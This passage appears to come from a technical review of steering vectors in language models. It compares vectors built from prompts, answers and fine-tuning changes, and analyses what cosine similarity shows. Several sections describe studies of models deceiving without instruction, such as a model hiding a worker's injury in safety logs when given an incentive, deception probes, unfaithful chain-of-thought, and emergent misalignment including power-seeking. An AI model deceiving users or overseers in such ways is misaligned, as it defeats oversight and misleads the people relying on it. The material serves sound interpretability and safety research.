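In these experiments, the activations came from just before the model answered. Ye and colleagues also built vectors from text that already contained the answer. They steered Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards four kinds of target: mentioning one of 11 things such as coffee, adopting one of seven styles such as anger, refusing every question, and giving nonsensical answers. They added the vector in the same way each time and changed only the source text and the readout position. An answer counted as a success if a judge model rated it as showing the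 target and still readable.

The table gives success rates averaged over the three models and up to five ways of turning activations into a vector, using the best layers and strengths from the search described earlier.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Vectors built from answers alone were the weakest, even though the answers show the target behaviour directly. Ye and colleagues conclude that states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour yield more effective vectors than text that already shows it. They note that Chen and colleagues, who compared source texts for a few persona traits, had reached a different conclusion.

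The ranking depends on how the researcher turns the activations into a vector. When Ye and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations without subtracting anything, prompts read at the last token scored 0.206, the lowest of the six sources. With a difference in means they scored 0.767, slightly below the 0.786 for prompts with answers averaged over all tokens. For styles alone, the scores were 0.934 and 0.969, respectively. Prompts with answers are the closest of the six to the persona-vector procedure, so the 0.198 for answers alone is weak evidence of how well persona vectors steer.

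Ye and colleagues then wrote prompts that stop just before the target appears. One for coffee ends with the unfinished answer "Mornings feel easier when I have my". They put an instruction, three examples, or both before the unfinished answer, and read the activations at the last token.

| Model | Instruction | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.338 | 0.160 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.201 | 0.640 |
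| Gemma-2-9B | 0.557 | 0.281 | 0.625 |

Examples alone did worst in every model, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' experiments demonstrations gave stronger vectors than instructions did, possibly because a few word pairs define a task almost completely, while three answers that mention coffee could share other features. In both studies, instructions and examples generally worked better together.

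An answer that starts out angry usually stays angry. Its activations therefore reflect both the anger already written and the anger still to come, which could explain why answer-based vectors sometimes work. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues used 16 relation tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and chemical symbols, which are finished once the answer appears. Vectors from all three kinds of prompt steered far better than vectors from completed pairs. The researchers scored these tasks by matching the correct word, so errors by a judge model can't explain the gap. But they took activations from the last token of each prompt and averaged them over all tokens of each completed pair, so the source text and the readout position changed together. A single completed pair, with no instruction or examples before it, also gives the model little indication of the task until its last word.

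The projection test avoids a change of task. Ye and colleagues took the main direction u of the differences between target and neutral prompts, read just before the answer, and removed it from each answer-based vector v:

v′ = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²) u

The new vector v′ is orthogonal to u, so if v steers only because it contains u, v′ should have no effect. With v′ in place of v, success for vectors from prompts with answers fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. For vectors from answers alone, it fell by 0.03 to 0.07 from scores that were already low.

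The drop shows that answer-based vectors share a component with prompt-based vectors, and that this component contributes to steering. Some of this overlap is guaranteed for vectors built from prompts with answers, because they average over all the tokens, including the instruction and the last token before the answer. Vectors built from answers alone include no prompt text, so their smaller drop is better evidence that the two sources share a direction for reasons other than shared text. More than half of the original success remained after the removal in every case, so a single shared direction does not fully explain the steering. Some of the drop might also come from disturbing the vector at all, which could be tested by removing the direction for an unrelated target.

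### Tail subtraction

Activations read just before an answer also reflect the question, the chat format and the opening words of the answer. Ye and colleagues measured this by rerunning each prompt without the instruction and examples. The remaining prompt, which they call the tail, keeps the final question and the opening words of the answer. The average cosine similarity between the full and tail activations was 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Much of a prompted activation would therefore be there without the instruction and examples.

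Tail subtraction removes that part by subtracting the tail activation from the full activation for each prompt. The table gives the success rates for vectors made by averaging and for two alternatives, one that uses the prompted activations alone and one that subtracts activations from separate neutral prompts.

| Model | Prompted activations alone | Minus neutral prompts | Minus the matched tail |
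|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

Tail subtraction also did best when Ye and colleagues used the main direction of variation instead of the average, with success rates of 0.862, 0.590 and 0.770 for the models in the same order.

In the notation used earlier, the tail-subtracted activation is h(p, q) − h(q), where p is the instruction with the examples and q is the question with the opening of the answer. The average of these differences is the mean prompt-induced shift. The most effective recipe in the study is therefore also the most exact copy of the prompt's effect on the activations at that layer and token, and its cosine with the mean shift on its own source prompts is 1 by construction.

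Tail subtraction would rank first among the three recipes on both steering success and similarity to the effect of prompting. That agreement would not show that steering works to the extent that it imitates a prompt. Only the steering success could have come out differently, because Ye and colleagues tested the vectors on new questions that did not mention the target.

It's also unclear why tail subtraction works better than subtracting neutral prompts. One possible reason is that the generic instruction component may help steering. That component remains after tail subtraction but should largely cancel against the neutral prompts, which contain instructions of their own. Another possible reason is that the neutral prompts also replace the opening words of the answer, so that local content cancels less exactly than it does with a matched tail. Subtracting a prompt with an unrelated instruction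 but the same question and opening words would separate the two explanations. If the resulting vector steered as well as the tail-subtracted one, exact matching would be the reason.

### Reading the same content at different tokens

Vectors from prompts and vectors from answers usually also differ in the token position where activations are read, which can lower their cosine similarity even when the sources carry the same information about the target. Subtraction removes whatever a position contributes regardless of the instruction, but not the instruction's effect on the next word, which differs between positions. For example, at the last token of the prompt, an instruction to be angry affects how the model begins its response, whereas halfway through the response it affects how the model continues.

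Suppose both vectors contain the same trait component, with a squared length of 2. The last-token vector also has a part related to beginning an angry answer, and the response average has a part related to continuing one, each with a squared length of 6. If these two parts are orthogonal to each other and to the trait component, the cosine between the vectors is 2/8 = 0.25. It would be 1 if both vectors contained only the trait component. The model might also encode the trait along different directions at different tokens. The cosine could then be zero even if both vectors distinguished angry from calm equally well. The prefilled answers in Braun's comparison of prompt formats moved the readout in this way.

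*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports very large differences in steering across 512 concepts, depending on the position of the token the vector came from. No position is best for every target. Contrary to Ye and colleagues' overall result, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that averaging over all tokens worked better than using the last token when the target was a language. The paper's explanation is that the last token is often punctuation, which gives little information about the language of the text. Similarly, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that vectors for personal values steered best when they came from the whole response. Vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens were weaker, and in Llama-3.1 some of them lowered the score for the value.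 A language or a value is present throughout a text, which may be why averaging suits these targets better than it suits antonyms.

Changing the earlier text can also change a vector's direction, even when the activation is read at the same position. Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from the activation at a yes-or-no answer, then placed examples before the question. After one example, the cosine similarity with the original vector dropped suddenly and the vector became much longer.

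Before comparing sources, researchers can measure how much a vector depends on where it is read. They can build two vectors from the same prompts and responses, one read at the last prompt token and one averaged over the response, and take the cosine between them. If that cosine is 0.3, then a cosine of 0.25 between an instruction vector read at the last prompt token and an answer vector averaged over the response is no evidence that instructions and answers carry different content. A cosine of 0.25 between an instruction vector and an answer vector read at the same position would be stronger evidence, although the layout of the prompts could still explain it.

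### What partial overlap supports

Overlap between an instruction vector and a demonstration vector is better evidence than agreement between two wordings, because the wording component can't produce it. But the prompts still have things in common. Davidson and colleagues ended both kinds with the same question-and-answer template and scored heads by their effect on the same correct answers. They also averaged the scores over all tasks, so the four to seven common heads help with many tasks. The overlap therefore supports the claim that instructions and demonstrations share some general mechanisms for carrying out a task, but it doesn't show that the model represents "antonym" in the same way in both cases.

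Testing that narrower claim requires the control with unrelated targets described earlier, applied across the two kinds of prompt. The antonym vector from instructions should be closer to the antonym vector from demonstrations than to the demonstration vectors for plurals or translation. Even a low cosine can then be informative. If the antonym pair has a cosine of 0.15 and every mismatched pair is near 0.02, most of that small similarity comes from the shared task.

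Little overlap between the vectors doesn't show that their sources have nothing in common, for the reasons given above about layout and readout position. A steering test with matched readouts would help, since two vectors in different directions can still cause the same behaviour. All the sources in these studies either request the target or display it, so even close agreement between them wouldn't show whether a vector built from instructed deception matches deception that nobody asked for.

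## Vectors from behaviour that no instruction asked for

To compare instructed with uninstructed deception, researchers need cases in which the model deceives without being told to. A vector from such cases contrasts responses to prompts that contain no instruction about honesty, so it shares no instruction wording or generic instruction component with the vector from instructed deception. How the researchers built the two vectors then explains much less of any agreement between them.

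### Two sets of deceptive answers

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, made this comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios for both datasets. Each system prompt gives the model a role and a fact, and the user asks about the fact. In one scenario, the model plays a fleet operator who knows that an autonomous delivery needed remote help to finish, and the user asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery on its own.

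In the instructed dataset, Luikham ran every scenario with an instruction to answer honestly, and again with instructions to deceive by fabrication (asserting something false) or by omission (leaving out relevant facts). Luikham labelled each response according to its instruction, regardless of what the model wrote.

The spontaneous dataset has no such instruction, but each scenario gives the model a reason to deceive. In one, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failure has injured a worker, and reporting this would bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. GPT-4.1 mini rated each response from 0 to 3 for each kind of deception and judged whether it was honest overall. Luikham counted a response as deceptive if one kind scored 3 or if GPT-4.1 mini judged it dishonest. Luikham also dropped responses in which two kinds tied and matched the number of honest responses to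 the number of deceptive ones.

For each dataset and each kind of deception, the vector is the difference in means between deceptive and honest responses. In the instructed dataset, the same scenarios appear among both the deceptive and the honest responses, so their content cancels. In the spontaneous dataset, the model always chose the most likely next token, so it gave only one response to each prompt. The honest and deceptive responses therefore come from different scenarios. The presence of an incentive cancels, but anything that makes some scenarios more tempting than others stays in the vector.

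These are the cosines between the instructed and spontaneous vectors at layer 35 of 80:

| Kind of deception | Average over the response | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.519 | 0.052 |
| Omission | 0.435 | 0.008 |

Luikham gives the chance level as 0.011, which is 1/√8192, the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in a residual stream with 8,192 entries. The response cosines are about 40 times larger. If the two vectors have equal length and their unshared parts are orthogonal, a cosine of 0.519 means they share about half of their squared length.

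Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In both datasets, a fabricated answer contradicts a fact in the system prompt, and such answers may share a style, such as opening with a flat denial. This style could make the vectors similar even if the model had different internal states when ordered to deceive and when tempted to. Comparing instructed fabrication with spontaneous omission would help test this. If that cosine were also near 0.5, the similarity would have little to do with the kind of answer the model wrote.

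When Luikham removed the direction associated with the difference between the two settings from the deception vectors, the cosine between the vectors rose, which suggests that the original cosines understate the agreement.

### Why the agreement appears only in the response

At the last prompt token, the model has processed the whole prompt but generated nothing. In the instructed dataset, the two sides of the subtraction differ only in the instruction, so the vector is the instruction's effect, including the effect of its wording. The spontaneous dataset has no such instruction, and the model may not yet have settled on a deceptive answer.

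A probe supports this reading. Luikham trained one on the last prompt token of the spontaneous scenarios to predict whether the response would be deceptive. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on honest and on deceptive responses, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. A vector with so little information about deception can hardly align with any other deception vector. The near-zero cosines therefore don't show that the model represents the two kinds of deception differently.

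In both datasets, the responses contain text in which the model misleads the user, so vectors computed over the response have something in common. But, as with persona vectors, the instruction is still in the context during the instructed responses. This adds an instruction component, which would lower the cosine even if deception had the same direction in both datasets.

### Detectors and steering vectors transfer differently

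Luikham also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other. The table gives the results at layer 35.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed responses | Instructed responses | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | 0.934 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous responses | 0.893 |

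The probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception, while the probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.893 on spontaneous deception. Part of this gap is because instructed deception is easier to detect. The two probes kept 98.0% and 95.6%, respectively, of the accuracy of a probe trained on the dataset they were tested on.

The 0.893 is also the instructed probe's best result, obtained at layer 35 and the last prompt token. The same kind of probe scored 0.638 at layer 30 and 0.500 at layers 20 and 25. Probes trained on spontaneous responses scored at least 0.82 on instructed responses at all five layers tested.

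The difference is much clearer when the probe has to identify the kind of deception. Trained on spontaneous responses, it recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. Trained on instructed responses, it recognised 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, and it classified most spontaneous deception as honest. We would expect this from a probe that had learned to detect an order to deceive, since the spontaneous prompts contain none. Luikham suggests instead that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels kept the probe trained on spontaneous responses from relying on features of one setting.

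To steer the model, Luikham scaled each vector to length one and added it at layers 19 to 32, at every token. The judge then scored the answers for deception from 0 to 100. The table shows results for vectors from the last prompt token. In each pair, the first score comes from subtracting the vector and the second from adding it, both at strength 1.

| Prompts | Kind of deception | No steering | Instructed vector | Spontaneous vector |
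|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed | Fabrication | 92.8 if told to deceive, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed | Omission | 80.2 if told to deceive, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

On the instructed prompts, the vector was subtracted when the model was told to deceive and added when it was told to be honest. Random vectors had little effect. For example, adding six of them at the same strength left spontaneous fabrication between 3.9 and 7.3.

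Luikham concludes that instructed vectors transfer better, the reverse of the result for probes. This holds for fabrication, where the instructed vector was stronger on the spontaneous prompts than the vector built from spontaneous behaviour. But for omission on the same prompts, the spontaneous vector was stronger in both directions. The instructed vector's advantage on the instructed prompts is expected, since it was built in that setting. The spontaneous fabrication vector may also be noisier, because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction and there were few examples to build it from.

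Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so there was also little of it to suppress. Luikham therefore took the spontaneous scenarios in which the unsteered model fabricated and counted how many became honest with steering. Subtracting the instructed vector made 96.6% of them honest and subtracting the spontaneous vector 86.2%, compared with an average of 35% for random vectors. The smallest number of scenarios that gives the first two percentages is 29, in which case the two vectors would differ by three scenarios.

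The position that gave the highest cosines didn't give the best steering. Adding the instructed fabrication vector from the last prompt token raised fabrication on spontaneous prompts to 84.8, but the version averaged over the response raised it only to 41.0. When Luikham subtracted the vector, the response version also did more damage, raising perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) from 4.8 to 48, compared with 7.3 for the last-token version.

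Vectors with a cosine near zero at layer 35 changed behaviour in both settings, even though a probe could barely detect deception at the token that the spontaneous vector came from. Averaging removes much of the noise, so a difference in means can contain a small, consistent signal that is hard to see in any single activation. Scaling the vector to length one then makes the small difference as strong as a large one. Steering took place at layers 19 to 32, where the cosines may differ from those at layer 35.

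### What limits the deception result

Luikham tested only one model, and the same language model wrote both sets of scenarios in a similar layout. The system prompts in the spontaneous scenarios also state an incentive to deceive, so the results don't show whether the model would deceive in the same way in ordinary use, without one.

One judge both labelled the spontaneous responses and scored the steered answers, which risks the same circularity as the persona-vector procedure. Luikham rated 120 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on 85% for fabrication and 82% for omission. The judge sometimes counted a missing fact as an omission when the user didn't need it, so short answers could have received both omission labels and high omission scores.

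Incoherent answers cause a similar problem. When Luikham subtracted the spontaneous omission vector from the response tokens on prompts that ordered omission, the omission score rose from about 80 to 95 instead of falling, and the coherence score dropped to 48 out of 100. Garbled answers also leave out the facts, so the higher omission score is weak evidence about deception.

### Mentioning a cue without being told to

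*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* also starts from behaviour that no instruction requests. The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. Its written reasoning sometimes mentions the cue and sometimes doesn't. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues built vectors to make it mention the cue more often, in four ways:

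- **Judged responses:** the average activation over the model's own responses that mention the cue, minus the average over those that don't.
- **Templates:** the same subtraction, with prewritten completions in place of the model's responses.
- **Optimisation for one cue:** a vector that gradient descent adjusts until the model is likely to produce completions that mention that cue.
- **Optimisation for any cue:** the same, with one fixed completion in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

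They compared the four vectors for the Stanford cue on graduate-level science questions, using a single layer in each model.

| Model | Judged and template vectors | The two optimised vectors | Largest absolute cosine between an optimised vector and either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

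The 0.80 is fairly good evidence of a common direction, because the model wrote one set of responses and the researchers wrote the other. But both vectors contrast text that mentions a Stanford professor with text that doesn't, so some of the agreement may come from those words. Vectors for different cues had cosines of up to 0.82 in this model, which suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation.

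Template vectors for different cues agree more than that. At one shared middle layer, their average cosine was 0.88 in Gemma-3 4B, 0.71 in Qwen-3.5 9B and 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B. The agreement was as high in the smallest model, where steering did almost nothing, as in the largest, where it worked. If the templates for different cues use similar sentences, much of this agreement comes from the shared wording, as it does when instructions share a template.

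All four vectors had similar effects. With the Stanford cue on general exam questions, each raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that mentioned the cue by 0.24 to 0.28. The paper concludes that similar behaviour does not imply a shared direction. This is probably right, but the cosines come from the science questions, where the judged vector raised the share by only 0.06, with a 90% interval of ±0.09. Cosines between the vectors for the exam questions, where steering clearly worked, would test this better. Most of the effects in the smaller models are near zero, so their similarity is weak evidence.

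In Gemma-3 12B, a vector built from reasoning puzzles also made the model mention the cue more often on exam questions, although its cosine with the vector built from those questions was only 0.04. The puzzle vector comes from layer 3 and the exam vector from layer 10. Later layers transform anything added at layer 3, so the puzzle vector's effect could resemble the exam vector by layer 10. Researchers could test this by measuring how the puzzle vector shifts activations at layer 10 and comparing that shift with the exam vector.

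The effect also depended more on the questions than on the vector. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test questions, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the questions it was built for. The 0.97 is inflated because both effects were measured against the same unsteered responses and so share their noise. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, though smaller samples also lower it. If some questions respond to almost any steering, similar effects are weak evidence that two vectors represent the same thing.

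### Placing an unprompted model between two prompted extremes

Some researchers use vectors from instructed behaviour to measure a trait in a model that has no instruction to show it. The method of Ma and colleagues, introduced earlier, does this for five personality traits. With h₊, h₋ and h₀ as the average activations under encouraging, discouraging and neutral prompts, the fraction that places the neutral model on the line between the extremes is

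c = (h₀ − h₋)·(h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖²

If a judge gives the answers under the two extreme prompts average scores of s₊ and s₋, the neutral model's score is

s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

With extremes of 90 and 10 and c = 0.25, the score is 30. The judge never rates the neutral answers.

The formula assumes that the judge's score rises evenly along the line. Suppose the discouraging prompt puts the model at position 0 and the encouraging prompt puts it at position 4, but the judge's score stays at 0 up to position 2 and then climbs to 100 at position 4. The formula would give a neutral model at position 1 an interpolated score of 25, although the judge would score its answers 0.

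It also assumes that the trait has the same direction with and without an instruction. If the spontaneous direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the instructed one, as it roughly did for deception over the response in Llama-3.1-70B, the projection would capture only half of the spontaneous shift. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral model may lie off the line. They limit c to between 0 and 1 and average over sets of prompts, but neither step measures how far off the line the neutral model is. The distance from h₀ to the nearest point on the line would measure this without further data.

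Replacing the neutral prompt with no prompt would add another error. In the earlier case, the prompts shift activations by g + t and g − t, where g and t have equal length. An unprompted model has no shift, so its score c is 0.5 if g and t are orthogonal but 0.25 if their cosine is 0.5. The neutral prompt that Ma and colleagues use should remove most of this error, but the score then describes a model under a neutral instruction.

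Their scores changed much less than other measures did when the questions were reworded. The scores also differed from those the judge gave to free-form answers. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten sets of questions.

| Model | Trait | Judge's score for free-form answers | Interpolated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Extraversion | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Conscientiousness | 97.7 ± 1.9 | 86.6 ± 0.5 |
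| Llama-3-8B | Neuroticism | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The interpolated score was closer to 50 than the judge's in seven of the ten combinations of these models and the five traits. In the other three, it was further from 50 by about a point or less. An uneven relation between position and score could cause the shift towards 50, and so could noise in the reused negative mean, which pulls c towards 0.5. Stable scores are useful for comparing models, but Llama's 32.1 for neuroticism is a poor estimate of the judge's score.

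### Shifts caused by fine-tuning

Researchers can also produce behaviour without an instruction by fine-tuning a model, or training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security holes, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers can compare the resulting change in activations with vectors built from prompts.

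*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds the vector for such a change. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on identical prompts, subtracts the activations token by token, and averages the differences within each prompt and then over prompts. Since both models read the same text, the difference can't come from an instruction, but it includes everything else that training changed, such as style and answer length.

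*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares a fine-tuning change with persona vectors directly. A crosscoder is a network trained on the activations of two models to find a set of directions that describe both. In Qwen2.5-7B after training on risky financial advice, the direction most associated with misalignment had a cosine of 0.171 with the toxicity persona vector and 0.175 with the refusal one. No other direction had a higher cosine with either. The direction's index implies more than 14,000 candidates, but the highest cosine among that many random directions would average at most about 0.07.

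The agreement isn't circular, because the persona vectors come from prompts but the crosscoder direction doesn't. It isn't specific either, because the cosine with refusal is as high as the one with toxicity, and bad financial advice has no obvious link to refusing. Both persona vectors may contain a component common to prompted characters. *Delta-Crosscoder* also notes that earlier work found cosines of up to nearly 0.4.

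Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, use prompts to build neither side of their comparison. Their vector is the average activation over misaligned responses minus the average over aligned ones, and they compare it with the change that training on insecure code causes in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the model both with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and by updating all the weights on the same data. The cosine between the vector and the change was +0.17 with the smallest LoRA and −0.10 with full training. Misaligned answers made up 3.4% of the total after LoRA at low ranks and 0.3% after full training.

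The comparison could have failed, since the cosine's sign changed with the training method. But even the higher cosine, 0.17, is small. It means that only about 3% of the squared length of the change lies along the misalignment vector.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) decomposes GPT-4o's activations into many learned directions and ranks them by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning. Steering the original model with one of these directions, which the paper calls "toxic persona", made it misaligned, and steering the other way suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. The ranking used no persona prompts, but this procedure doesn't show whether a vector built from instructions to be toxic would have the same direction.

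Fine-tuning in general can also cause a change along a prompt-built vector, much as two instructions can match simply because both are instructions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless training data in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They built vectors for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, using 30 questions and, for each trait, five encouraging and five discouraging system prompts. They read activations at the last input token and used the layer where steering worked well, so the vectors depended on prompts and the choice of layer depended on steering.

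Nghiem and colleagues then fine-tuned four models and projected the change in activations on neutral prompts onto the seven vectors. A single pattern, mostly lower harmlessness and helpfulness and higher power-seeking, explained 78.6% of the variation in these changes. In Llama and Gemma, training on school mathematics moved the models in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far, so a cosine alone, which ignores distance, would have made the mathematics training look like a step towards misalignment.

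The seven projections together were more informative. Nghiem and colleagues used them to train a predictor of the misalignment rate on some datasets and tested it on others. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The prompt-built vectors evidently contain information about behaviour that no prompt requested. But extracting it required measured misalignment rates from earlier training runs, so the result doesn't show that each vector tracks its own trait.

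In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the prompt-built directions matter for what a model learns. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote each response under a neutral system prompt, then read it under a prompt describing a reckless speaker and again under one describing a careful speaker. Because the response was the same both times, the differences in activations came only from the descriptions. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four main directions of these differences.

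The directions for different areas overlapped by 0.513, on a scale where random directions overlap by about 0.001. If the same descriptions of reckless and careful speakers were used for all four areas, some of that overlap comes from their wording. A control used contrasts in style, such as formal versus casual. The core shared by the persona directions overlapped the style core by only 0.182, so most of the persona core is not a general response to changing the prompt.

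Nadaf then removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. The directions came from a model that had seen none of the harmful training data, so they were not guaranteed to play a role in the fine-tuning. The choice of trait was still informed, since that data could fairly be described as the work of a reckless adviser.

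Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The directions might be specific to misalignment, or the model might need them to learn any bad advice. Removing the style directions during the same training would be a stricter control than removing random ones, because the style directions also come from prompts and affect how the model writes.

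## What a successful steering effect adds to a matching direction

Researchers who find that a vector points the same way as prompting often defend the comparison by noting that adding the vector to the residual stream also makes the model flatter users, refuse requests or answer in German. Building the vector by subtraction guarantees part of its cosine with the effect of prompting, but it doesn't guarantee this change in behaviour. For the least steerable behaviours in Braun's comparison, vectors shifted answers the wrong way on about half of the questions. A steering effect on new questions is therefore evidence that the vector can change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that prompting works through the vector.

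### Sufficient and necessary directions

A successful steering effect shows that pushing activations along the direction, at that layer and strength, is enough to produce some of the flattery. An instruction to flatter may push activations along the same direction, or it may produce the same answers through a different mechanism. Adding the vector to an unprompted model doesn't show which of these happens.

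To find out, researchers can keep the instruction in the prompt and remove its effect along the vector. With s as the prompt-induced shift, they replace each prompted activation with

h′ = h(p, q) − (s·v / ‖v‖²) v

The reset returns the projection on v to its unprompted value and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Suppose the model scores 10 for flattery without the instruction, 90 with it, and 30 with both the instruction and the reset. Then 60 of the 80 points that the instruction added depend on the direction. That figure would be the same whether adding v to the unprompted model gave a score of 20 or 90.

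A reset at one layer may understate the direction's role, because later layers can still access the instruction through attention and rebuild what the reset removed. The reset may also overstate that role if v contains a large generic instruction component, because the model may stop following instructions of any kind. Checking that an unrelated instruction, such as one to use British spelling, still works during the reset would help rule this out.

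### Directions that leave the output unchanged

Behaviour also can't single out one vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small steering strengths. Let o be the model's output, written as a list of scores for every possible next token. If the strength α is small, adding αv to an activation changes the output by approximately

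αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each output score changes for a small change in each entry of the activation. Now take a vector v₀ that the output doesn't respond to, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

In their toy case, the activation has three entries and the output depends only on the first two. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) therefore have the same effect on the output as v = (1, 0, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with v, and their cosine similarity with each other is −0.8.

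The argument works only if there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. The shape of J doesn't guarantee one, because a model has many more possible next tokens than entries in its residual stream, so every direction could in principle change some score slightly. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice J responds to far fewer independent directions than its shape allows.

The case is much firmer when the measurement is a single score per question, as it usually is in steering studies. To first order, adding v changes a judge's average score on question q by g·v, where g is the gradient of that score. The persona-vector procedure has 20 evaluation questions and so 20 gradients. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, the subspace orthogonal to all of them has at least 4,076 dimensions, and changing v within that subspace doesn't change any of the 20 scores. This depends on the linear approximation,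 which may fail for a vector strong enough to change behaviour visibly.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their proof. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and scored the answers with ready-made classifiers. Adding a random orthogonal vector to v changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But in this test the random vector had length one, and v was a difference in means that they don't appear to have rescaled. If v had length 5, its cosine similarity with the combined vector would be 0.98, so similar behaviour would be unsurprising.

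A second test compared v with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and their effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider the pair for sentiment in Llama the most striking, with a cosine of −0.54 and a difference of 0.19. However, a direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector. Reversing a vector reverses its effect to first order, so the match would survive only if both effects were close to zero. Steering with the reversed vector as well would show whether the match is meaningful.

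They also measured the output directly. They added to v an orthogonal vector of the same length and divided the resulting change in next-token scores by the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of that length. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they take as a sign that orthogonal directions disturb the output less. But the distance between two unrelated vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the orthogonal vector moved the scores as much as v did. If the effects of unrelated vectors are themselves unrelated, the reported ratios imply that an orthogonal vector moved the scores between 0.53 and 1.07 times as much as v. These directions clearly changed the output as a whole, even where the classifiers' scores for the trait barely moved.

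The proof still implies that equal behaviour doesn't prove a shared direction, since a vector and a prompt can raise the same score by moving activations in ways that have little in common. It also implies that a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared effect, because the two may differ mainly in directions that don't affect the score. Luikham's deception vectors are a likely example, since some had cosines near zero and still worked in each other's setting.

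A high cosine doesn't guarantee a similar effect either. Suppose the output is ten times as sensitive to the second entry of an activation as to the first. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) have a cosine of 0.96, but their effects on the output are (1, 0) and (1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.32. To test whether a vector and a prompt do the same thing, researchers could compare Jv with Js, or measure the change each causes a few layers later.

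### Prompting as a token-by-token intervention

Heyman and Vandeputte measure both activations and behaviour. They treat prompting as a shift Δᵢ at each response token i. This shift is large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token.

The instruction's influence also varies across layers. Heyman and Vandeputte isolated each layer's own contribution to the shift by cutting off that layer's access to the instruction. Some layers contributed almost nothing beyond the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with more active ones. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the last layer with a large contribution, or the one after it, was also the layer used for single-layer steering. This match was not guaranteed, but it is weaker evidence than eight out of nine suggests, because the pattern hardly varied between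 traits, the steering layer was always 16 or 20, and Heyman and Vandeputte set it themselves for one of the three models.

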